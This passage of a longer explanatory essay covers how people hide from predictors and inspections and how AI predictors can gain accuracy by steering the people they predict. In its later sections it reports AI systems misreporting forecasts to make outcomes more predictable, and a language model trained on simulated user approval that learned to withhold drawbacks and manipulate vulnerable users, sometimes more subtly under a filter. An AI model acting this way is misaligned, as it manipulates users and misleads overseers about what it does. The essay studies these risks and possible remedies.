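The usefulness of the data also depends on their purpose. A developer who used the training groups' choices in the ultimatum game to predict ordinary bargaining would overestimate how often people reject offers. A developer who wanted an AI to make offers that people consider fair might learn more from the same choices, provided that people were thinking about the AI and not the webcam. Behavior is similarly ambiguous when an assistant infers its user's goals from it and the user is trying to teach the assistant.

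The difficulty grows when only some people are trying to teach the AI. Suppose people who ignore a training notice accept 50% of $2 offers, while those who read it accept 30%. If a fifth of users read the notice, the overall acceptance rate is 46%, which describes neither group. If half of them later read it, the rate falls to 40%, and the developer may think people have become less tolerant of low offers when the only change is that more of them have read the notice. Recording who opened the notice would let the developer tell the difference.

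## Hiding from prediction and becoming unpredictable

Some people want a predictor to know less about them. Suppose an employer uses software to predict which employees will resign, partly from what they read online at work. An employee who is looking for another job could hide her search by clearing her browsing history or by searching on her own phone in the evening. A colleague with no plans to leave might give up a trade magazine he enjoys because it carries job advertisements and he worries about how that looks. Another colleague might toss a coin each lunchtime to decide whether to open a page of vacancies.

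Concealing or shifting a behavior keeps it out of the employer's records, even though it still happens. If the colleague gives up his magazine, the records stay correct, but he loses a harmless pleasure. The coin-tosser's visits all appear in the records, but the employer can learn nothing about his plans from them.

### Fish vendors who learned the schedule

A predictor's own records can't show how much people conceal, so researchers need a separate measurement that people don't know about. Two studies of inspections had such a measurement, but they tested how people adapt to surveillance with a pattern they can learn, not to AI.

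Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Chilean fish vendors work in groups that move between street markets on fixed weekdays. Inspectors visited 83 of 106 groups. They visited 39 on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and 44 on days that the researchers varied. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

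The researchers also sent mystery shoppers, who made about 900 visits and asked for hake even if they couldn't see any.

| Inspections | Change in the chance that a stall sold hake, compared with no inspections | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 points | 9.5 |
| Once a week | −16.2 points | 9.0 |

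Unpredictable inspections reduced sales by significantly more than predictable ones (p = 0.036). On a predictable schedule, the inspections had no clear effect.

Some vendors hid their hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were doing one or the other. The shoppers found no concealment in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one. In markets where inspections were the only intervention, the inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points. When the researchers also counted hidden fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

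Vendors also shifted their sales. A given vendor sold more hake, and was less likely to hide it, in markets and on weekdays where she hadn't met an inspector. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of schedules, because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit.

Spreading inspections out works only if there are enough of them. Suppose a day's hake is worth $20 to a vendor. If the fine is $200, she stops selling when she thinks the chance of an inspection is above 10%. If inspectors have a 30% chance of visiting one of her two markets and never visit the other, she stops selling only in the first. If they split the same effort evenly, the chance is 15% in each, and she stops in both. But with half as many inspectors, an even split gives 7.5% in each market and deters her in neither, so they would do better to concentrate on one, where the chance would be 15%. Gonzalez-Lira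 and Mobarak prove a general version of this result.

They also argue that frequent inspections can backfire in the short run. Each visit makes vendors expect more visits, but vendors also learn what inspectors overlook. After a fourth visit, nearly every vendor who still sold hake concealed it. However, the difference between weekly and twice-weekly inspections could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

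Some neighborhoods received letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban. Where this campaign ran without inspections, sales fell by an estimated 13.1 points, almost the same as with inspections alone, and no vendors concealed their fish. Vendors who hide hake from inspectors still have to let customers know they have it in order to sell it.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

In the United States, many air pollution monitors measure fine particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such sites. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. The five unmonitored days in each cycle didn't differ significantly from one another, so pollution fell on the monitored day and then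 returned to its usual level.

Little besides the monitoring calendar changes every six days, so other explanations are unlikely. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. The gap disappeared when a site closed, even though the official calendar continued. The gap was over 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

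After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have produced the gap by temporarily cutting emissions on monitored days. If they had moved emissions to unmonitored days instead, pollution on those days should have fallen after the monitor closed. But the satellite passed at about 10:30 each morning, so it could have missed emissions moved to the night.

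Local governments, which face the penalties if a county breaks the limit, may have contributed to the gap. Many issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which seems too few to explain the whole gap.

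With an average gap of 1.6%, the official record understates pollution by about 1.3%, because one day in six is cleaner. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite pattern, a county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic meter would record 14.9 and meet the limit of 15.

Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which wasn't statistically significant, so measuring twice as often may remove most of the incentive. In Chile, doubling the inspections seemed to make them less effective. Vendors learn where inspectors look by meeting them, but an air monitor has no blind spots of that kind. Cutting back every third day is also harder than cutting back every sixth.

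### Giving up lawful reading

People may also give up lawful activities for fear of how the authorities will interpret them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers began to report on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, which described how the US National Security Agency collected data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Most readers learned only that the surveillance existed, and had to guess what might attract attention.

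*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined 48 Wikipedia articles about topics on a government list of terrorism-related keywords, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." The articles had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | As a share of views in May 2013 |
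|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | −853,586 | almost 30% |
| Without the article on Hamas | −540,318 | just under 20% |
| The 31 most privacy-sensitive | −262,075 | over 25% |
| 25 articles about security agencies, for comparison | −1,099 | negligible |

The article on Hamas strongly affects the results because its readership jumped during two wars in Gaza, one before the disclosures and one after. Excluding that article, the trend also reversed after the disclosures, from an increase of about 30,000 views a month to a decrease of about 33,000.

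Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, though Penney takes it as a sign that people would avoid the topics.

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on questions such as how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by roughly 10% after that year's disclosures about US government surveillance. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell.

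The estimated size of the effect depends on the version of the study and the countries included. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) contains Tucker's summary of an earlier version, which put the fall in American searches at about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the American change "small but definite" and said reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words were wildly exaggerated.

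### The dispute over the cause

The Wikipedia study became evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the National Security Agency. The US Department of Justice hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to review it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney's model assumes a single change in June 2013 and would therefore attribute earlier changes to the disclosures. Of the 48 articles, 35 reached their highest readership before May 2013 and only two reached it in May. Salzberg also found no lasting decline in data through 2018.

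Some of these objections are weaker than others. The dates of the peaks prove little, because an article can have its busiest month in 2012 and still lose readers suddenly in June 2013. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell within the model's 95% confidence band. But such a band normally shows uncertainty about the trend line, so many individual months can fall outside it even if the model is correct.

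The timing of the news is a more serious problem. Excluding the Hamas article, total readership was highest in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. If people read about terrorism after the attack and then lost interest, the burst of reading would raise the end of the earlier trend line, and a return to normal would look like a sudden drop in June. Articles about security agencies might not have had the same burst, so comparing them with the terrorism articles doesn't rule this out.

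Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that Salzberg had illustrated the objection with articles that worried few people, such as those on Iran and Nigeria. Views of the four most privacy-sensitive articles did follow the predicted pattern, rising until June and then dropping. But those articles were about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, which people would also look up after a bombing. Penney also compared models that placed the change in March, April, May or June, which can help date the change but can't show what caused it.

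The Google study deals with this problem better, because Marthews and Tucker checked their results against news coverage and other time periods. The main uncertainty is whether people stopped making these searches or hid them. Some users moved to private search engines such as DuckDuckGo, whose traffic at the end of 2013 was 0.4% of Google's. To account for a 10% fall in risky searches, the people who moved there would need to have made them at least 25 times as often as the average Google user. That seems unlikely, though not impossible for such rare terms.

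If some people do stop reading about a topic, reading about it can become a better or worse sign of danger, depending on who stops. Suppose 10,000 people read an article about bombs and 10 of them are dangerous, or 1 in 1,000. If a quarter of the harmless readers stop, about 1 in 750 of the remaining readers is dangerous. If nine of the ten dangerous readers also switch to another source, the share falls to about 1 in 7,500. In all three cases, nearly everyone a system flagged for reading the article would be harmless.

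### Software and human monitors

Neither study shows whether people react differently when software does the monitoring. In experiments Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, people generated fewer ideas in a brainstorming task when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, was monitoring and evaluating them. In another experiment, people who imagined working in a call center said they would be more likely to resist monitoring by an algorithm than by a person. Presenting the monitoring as a way to help employees develop, rather than to evaluate them, reduced that resistance.

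These results concern performance and intentions, so they don't show how much people would hide. Someone who produces fewer ideas may be resentful, discouraged, or keeping unusual ideas to herself because she doubts that software will appreciate them. Only the last resembles a chilling effect, and an employer that saw fewer ideas in its records couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### Matching pennies

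Concealing and shifting require some knowledge of what a predictor observes. A person can instead make her choices unpredictable, which works even if the predictor has seen everything she has done and knows her method. The standard model of this is a game called matching pennies. A player secretly chooses heads or tails, and a predictor guesses which. The predictor wins if the guess is right, and otherwise the player wins.

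Suppose the player chooses heads with probability q and the predictor guesses heads with probability p. The predictor is right when both are heads or both are tails, so

hit rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is one half, this is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half whatever p is. A faster computer or a longer record of past choices can't raise it. If q is 0.6, a predictor that always guesses heads is right 60% of the time. An even mixture is therefore the only one that guarantees the predictor is right no more than 50% of the time.

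The choices must also be independent. A player who strictly alternates between heads and tails chooses each half the time, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every choice. A player who switches 60% of the time may also choose each half the time, but always predicting a switch will be right 60% of the time. After about a hundred rounds, that switching rate is two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so even a simple program can start to exploit it.

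The sister who did the opposite of every forecast about the gym could make them all wrong, but only because she heard them first. Someone who chooses at random between two options doesn't need to know the forecast, though they will make it wrong only half the time.

The game also explains the result in Chile, where the inspectors were the ones who gained by being unpredictable. The same reasoning applies to surprise audits, including unannounced reviews of AI systems.

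When a person randomizes her choices, how often she picks each option can still be predictable. If she makes a thousand choices by flipping a fair coin for each, she will get between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. A company that needs to know only how often she does something can still plan around her.

In matching pennies, both sides of the coin are worth the same, but people usually prefer one of their options. Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes and the alternative takes 40. If she always takes the faster route, a predictor that has these travel times will be right every day. To reduce its accuracy to 60%, she has to take the slower route on 40% of days, which adds four minutes to her average trip. Reducing it to 50% adds five. Few people would accept a longer average commute to make a navigation app's predictions less accurate.

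### How well people randomize

A person can play matching pennies perfectly by tossing a coin and playing whichever side comes up. People who try to choose randomly in their heads usually switch too often, because long runs of the same choice don't feel random to them.

People can learn to act more randomly with practice. In 1986, the psychologist Allen Neuringer reported experiments in which people tried to press two keys in a random order. At first, their sequences clearly differed from random ones. Neuringer then gave them feedback on five statistical measures of their sequences, and on ten in a second experiment. After long training, their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures. A program designed to look for other patterns might still have found some.

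Without such training, even a crude program can predict people well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote one that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from patterns in their earlier presses. When he challenged Berkeley students to beat it, the program was right between 70% and 80% of the time. Aaronson couldn't beat it either, even though he knew exactly how it worked. Against one student, who said he had just used his free will, the program was right only 50% of the time. This was a classroom demonstration, not a controlled study, and with many players, a few will do well partly by luck.

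Later programs also adapt when a person changes strategy. In 2020, Lei Wang, Wenbin Huang and colleagues reported a contest in which 52 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program. The program combined several simple models, each based on a different number of earlier moves, and relied on whichever had recently done best. It beat more than 95% of the players. Against someone who chose at random, it would have been as likely to lose a match as to win it. The result shows that nearly everyone was somewhat predictable, but because a win over 300 rounds can be narrow, it doesn't show that the program usually predicted their next move correctly.

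In these games, people were trying hard to be unpredictable and had nothing else to think about. The applicant in a job interview has other things on her mind, and random answers wouldn't get her the job.

### What evasion does to the record

People who hide also change the data that a predictor learns from. Sometimes data are missing because those who collect them prefer not to know. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether American local governments skip air pollution measurements when they expect bad air. It checked whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the same governments had warned the public about pollution. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

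A few missing days can change an average considerably. Suppose pollution is 40 on a tenth of days and 12.5 on the rest, for a true average of 15.25. If the monitor is off on half of the high-pollution days, the recorded average is about 13.9. Only 5% of the data are missing, but a county that exceeds a limit of 15 appears to meet it comfortably. If the same number of missing days had been random, the average would hardly have changed.

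Records can also cover the wrong places. Suppose inspectors visit only one of a group's two markets. After a few weeks, 10% of stalls there sell hake, compared with 50% in the other market. The inspectors' log shows a rate of 10%, but the true rate is 30%. If they train a model on this log to decide where to go next, the model will have no evidence of a problem in the unvisited market, so they may never inspect it. Each new round of data will seem to confirm the model, as with the bank's performatively stable model. Occasional visits to randomly chosen markets would break the cycle.

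Evasion can distort a study designed to detect it. In Chile, some vendors in inspected markets stopped opening their stalls, and the mystery shoppers could visit only open stalls. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak corrected for this, the estimated effect of the inspections increased. A study that follows only the people who remain visible can therefore underestimate how much a policy has changed behavior.

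Finally, a predictor can use a person's choice to hide as information about them. Suppose employees can choose whether to let software score their work records, and their scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The employer assigns everyone who hides their record the average score that the hidden records would have earned. If everyone hid, that would be 50, so employees who would score more than 50 would show their records. The average among those still hiding would then be 25, so employees above 25 would show theirs, and so on until almost nobody hid. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed versions of it in 1981. It requires records that people can't fake and can show at no cost.

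Unraveling stops earlier if some people hide on principle, whatever their records contain. The table assumes that their scores are also spread evenly, so they average 50, and that everyone else hides only if it raises their score.

| Share who hide on principle | Score given to everyone who hides |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 100% | 50 |

If only 1% of employees hide their records on principle, they lose an average of 41 points, because most of the others who hide have poor records. The employer's inference is accurate for hidden records as a group but badly wrong about many of the people who hide because they value their privacy. Hiding becomes safer as more people do it for reasons unrelated to their records. If the software couldn't access anyone's record without a good reason, a hidden record would reveal nothing about the employee.

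## AI systems that gain by making people easier to predict

Someone who tosses a coin to choose a route makes a predictor less accurate by becoming less predictable. A predictor can also become more accurate because its outputs make people more predictable. Some AI researchers worry about this because of a short argument:

1. Developers select a system for the accuracy of its predictions.
2. The system's outputs affect the people it predicts.
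3. Some outputs leave people easier to predict than others do.
4. Selection therefore favors those outputs, whether or not anyone intended it.

The claims about people are plausible. In Naito and Shirado's five-round game, for example, the AI that always predicted two-boxing became more accurate even though its prediction never changed. Whether the conclusion follows depends mainly on what kind of accuracy developers select for.

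### Which systems get the reward

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low error after deployment. Suppose a company is thinking of replacing its current model with a new one. Then

error of the new model in use = its error on today's population + the change in that error once people respond to it

A model reduces the first term by learning and the second by steering people. Training on finished records can reward only learning, because the model's outputs can't change those records. The model may still influence people once a company uses it, but its training didn't reward that influence.

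Choosing between models by their results in use also rewards steering. *Performative Power* gives the example of A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions on different users. Suppose a video platform tries two recommenders for a month and keeps the one that predicts clicks better. The winner may have predicted better because it narrowed its users' tastes. The platform would still treat the better predictions as a success, even if nobody there wanted users' tastes to narrow.

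A model that keeps learning from users' reactions may be rewarded for making people easier to predict, depending on how it is trained. Ordinary retraining treats the latest reactions as given, so it moves toward a stable model and doesn't reward the model for having changed people. A training method that also calculates how the model's outputs changed those reactions does reward it for those changes.

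Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a system that compares several forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score. If the system can predict how people will react to each forecast, it will tend to choose forecasts that make the outcome more certain. Hudson also suggests that a model trained only on past data might start doing this when it can influence outcomes. This is more speculative, since the model's training never rewarded influence.

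Companies can have the same incentive even if their models don't. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, consider internet platforms that sell predictions about their users. Such a platform could make its predictions look more accurate by nudging users toward the predicted behavior. Suppose it sells a shop a list of likely buyers of running shoes while showing those people videos about running. The list will look accurate in the platform's own tests, but fewer of those people may buy shoes if the videos stop. Shmueli and Tafti don't offer evidence that any platform does this.

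### When a forecast moves the event

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Squared error is one such rule. If a forecaster reports a probability p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first term, and does so by reporting q. Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, and John McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

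If the forecast does affect the event, a forecaster can also reduce the second term by pushing q toward 0 or 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies squared error to the paper's invented formula for how readers react.

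| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain, and making that forecast raises the chance of a run to 95%. An honest forecast of 10% would leave the bank fairly safe but score worse.

In this example, ordinary retraining could cause a run even though it wouldn't optimize for one. Any starting forecast below 60% would lead to 10%, and one above 60% would lead to 90%.

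The incentive to misreport can exist even when only one forecast is self-consistent. The bank that lent to two kinds of borrower had only one stable model, yet it could lower its error by exaggerating the difference between the two kinds. A small exaggeration reduces error because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from making the event more certain grows roughly in proportion to it.

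Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the influence of forecasts on events varies smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it is at the edge of the possible range. They also simulated 948 cases, each with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by about as much as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

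When there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect a yes-or-no event, some scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But these rules must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

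### Experiments with simulated people

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a system to exploit such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system's own behavior causes. In one test, a program forecasts two numbers each round. Both vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round.

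If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest forecasts give a total squared error of 2 per round on average. Always forecasting slightly above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that number's error but removes the error of 1 on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this, because each training step was based only on the current round.

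The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to forecast above 0.5. The error measure had not changed, so a developer who adopted this method only to speed up training could get steering as a side effect.

Rewarding only immediate results doesn't reliably prevent this either. In another test, a program could give up some reward now to get more in the next round. A simple learning algorithm that was supposed to ignore future rewards still kept making this sacrifice in three of five runs, even without selection among programs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it was often making the sacrifice again when it received the benefit of an earlier one.

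Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in topics the site showed them, and came back more often if they liked the top story. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster and changed readers' interests more. Among equally accurate recommenders, this training led to larger changes in interests only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence. The researchers built that influence into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can exploit it, but not how much influence real news sites have.

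Other simulations reward engagement instead of accuracy. The argument is similar, since people with strong, uniform tastes can be easier to please as well as to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' tastes toward a single point more than one trained for immediate engagement did. One of their measures was how well the recommendations would suit the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. By that measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one.

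Training systems to be short-sighted can prevent some harmful recommendations but encourage others, so it may not always be the right choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw some. The first conspiracy recommendation scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Clickbait, by contrast, scores well immediately but reduces trust later, so only a short-sighted system recommends it.

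Language models can also learn to influence the people who rate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on approval from simulated users. Some of these users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful step. When only 2% of users in a therapy setting were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

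Extra safety training during the process did little to stop this. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model was rewarded for users' approval rather than for predicting them accurately, and the users were themselves language models, so this is indirect evidence about prediction. But it shows that a language model can learn from feedback alone which users it can influence. A company that checked only average behavior would probably miss influence on one user in fifty.

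### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads before the outcome is known. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on this problem tried to remove the forecaster's influence altogether, for example by having an AI predict what would happen in a world that its forecast can't affect. A newspaper could seal a random 5% of its forecasts until the outcome is known and score only those. Influencing readers would then not improve the AI's score, because only forecasts they hadn't seen would count.

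Readers cannot use the sealed forecasts when they are made, and 1,000 forecasts yield only about 50 scores. The published forecasts give the chance of a bank run if nobody sees the forecast. Most readers want to know the chance once everyone has seen it, which may be very different.

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each available decision. The forecast then can't affect the outcome of a given decision, but the forecaster can still influence which decision people make. Suppose an employer wants to keep an employee who is thinking of leaving. She would stay with 50% probability if offered better hours and 25% if offered a bonus. The numbers come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that Hudson reuses.

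The employer scores an AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the AI is honest, the employer offers the employee better hours and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If the AI falsely puts the chance that she would stay if offered better hours at 20%, the employer offers the bonus instead. The AI's expected score then rises to −0.56, because she is 75% likely to leave once offered the bonus, which makes her easier to predict. Nobody can catch the error, since nobody sees what she would have done with better hours.

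Hudson proved that competition between forecasters can remove this incentive. The employer asks two AIs and gives each its own score minus the other's. For each offer, the employer believes whichever forecast is higher. If both falsely forecast 20% for better hours, the employer offers the bonus and each scores zero. But if one switched to 50%, the employer would offer better hours, and that AI would beat the other by 0.22 on average. Making the employee more predictable no longer helps either AI, because it raises both scores equally.

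The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one has no information and always predicts 50%, and the employer averages the two forecasts. If the informed AI falsely predicts 20% for better hours, the averages are 35% for better hours and 37.5% for the bonus. The employer offers the bonus, and the informed AI gains 0.13 over its rival, compared with nothing if it reports its true estimates. In Hudson's small simulation, competition still worked when the forecasters disagreed somewhat. Without competition, programs became more accurate about the actions people took but less accurate about the full set of options, and their users ended up worse off.

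The decisions also have to be specific. Hudson notes that if a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that the meal will disappoint can still lead the professor to order something cheap. Someone has to write out the detailed options, though Hudson shows that a system can search a long list of them efficiently.

Krueger and colleagues tried the simpler method of moving programs between copies of an environment, so that the benefits of one program's influence went to whichever program came next. This nearly eliminated steering in the abstract tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

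A regulator could instead try to limit how far a company can move people at all. *Performative Power* defines a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause with any action available to it:

P = the maximum, over the company's possible actions, of the average distance between each person's current data and their data after that action

Steering can then reduce the company's error by at most 4LP, where L limits how quickly the error can change as a person's data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.04, so the company has little reason to do anything but learn. In a simplified market where two companies offer interchangeable services, competition reduces each company's power to zero. Personalization increases power because a company can then push each person as far as that person will go.

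A company's power to steer people's behavior is hard to measure. Experiments that swap the order of search results or advertisements show the minimum power a company has, but a guarantee against steering requires an upper limit. A cap on this power would also restrict useful influence, because the measure is based on how much behavior changes, regardless of whether the change was good for anyone.

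Developers can also penalize influence directly. In the 2022 recommender simulations, Carroll and colleagues penalized changes in users' tastes that differed from those they considered safe. The short-term recommender scored 40% worse on their measure than the one trained with the penalty. But the penalty also discourages any change they didn't count as safe, including a new interest the user would be glad to have.

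### When people want to be steered

Some predictions are useful because they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alert that warns a driver of a collision in time to avoid it. Scoring such a system on whether the predicted collision happens would penalize it for helping the driver avoid one.

Shmueli and Tafti describe a worse possibility with an app that predicts mental health problems and is meant to reduce stress. Suppose the app predicts that a group of users has an 80% chance of burning out.

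| What happens after the prediction | Share who burn out | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The app helps them | 40% | 0.40 |
| The app does nothing | 80% | 0.16 |
| The app makes them more stressed | 95% | 0.07 |

A developer who selected versions of the app by their accuracy would favor the ones that harmed people most. The app could instead make two forecasts for a person, such as an 80% chance of burnout without help and a 40% chance with it. Both would be accurate, but withholding help would still lower the expected error from 0.24 to 0.16. The developer therefore has to judge decisions about who gets help by how many people burn out, not by the accuracy of the forecasts.

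A forecast of what happens to people without help is harder to check, because someone has to go without it. Old records can mislead if they don't account for who received help. Krueger and colleagues recount a case in which asthma patients with pneumonia had a lower predicted risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less because of that prediction would have put them in danger. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that warnings about pupils who may not graduate raise similar problems for training and evaluation, even though schools want those warnings to change the outcome.

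Nearly everyone agrees that avoiding a collision is good, but people disagree more about influence on a person's tastes or values. Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose allowing influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about would judge it at least as good as having no system. A collision alert would normally pass this test, but the conspiracy recommendations fail because the man's original self objects.

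The test can also rule out influence that people later appreciate. A smoker may resent daily health warnings but be grateful for them after quitting. If he would now prefer no app to one that sends the warnings, the test forbids them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and found that each could either lead to unwanted influence or be too cautious to be useful. They also point out that the mathematics of the conspiracy example could describe a change most people would welcome, so a developer can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a system's influence is welcome.

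## AI systems that model the people who oversee them

An AI system has to guess what its principals want. Principals are the people or organizations it acts for and answers to, and they are often the ones who check its work. If they behave differently because they know the system is learning from them, it may draw the wrong conclusions about what they want or would allow.

### Where such models are in use

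Developers train chatbots on people's judgments of their responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the pooled comparisons to train the chatbot, either directly or through a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard approach for the most advanced models. The usual formula assumes that if two responses have scores a and b, people prefer the first with probability

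1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons.

Assistants also keep records of individual users. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

Other systems predict what a user would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an imagined personal assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and refusals to learn when it can stop asking. In August 2026, Anthropic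 replaced permission requests with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), a classifier blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and checks whether actions match what the user intended.

A simple argument suggests that such systems will fail:

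1. The system relies on a model of its principals.
2. The principals know this.
3. They change their behavior because of it.
4. The model is therefore wrong where people most need it to be right.

AI systems rely to different degrees on their models of the people who oversee them. For example, Hedwig's users can forbid changes to a particular folder, and the program enforces that rule regardless of what it has learned about them.

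People who oversee an AI system often know only part of how it works. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 73.0% thought they fully understood what their agents did. But almost half of the 18 people they interviewed said they understood their agents only partly or not at all, and some were unsure how an agent decided when to ask for permission. They may want to influence the system but not know how, like the participants in Nairobi who hadn't seen the formula.

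There is some evidence that people change their behavior when they know they are training a system. For example, players rejected more unfair offers when they knew they were training an AI. Wu and colleagues presented their study as training an assistant, so their participants may have been showing it how to behave rather than what they would allow on a busy day. But if people want the system to understand them, changing their behavior may help it do so.

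### Teaching an assistant that shares one's goal

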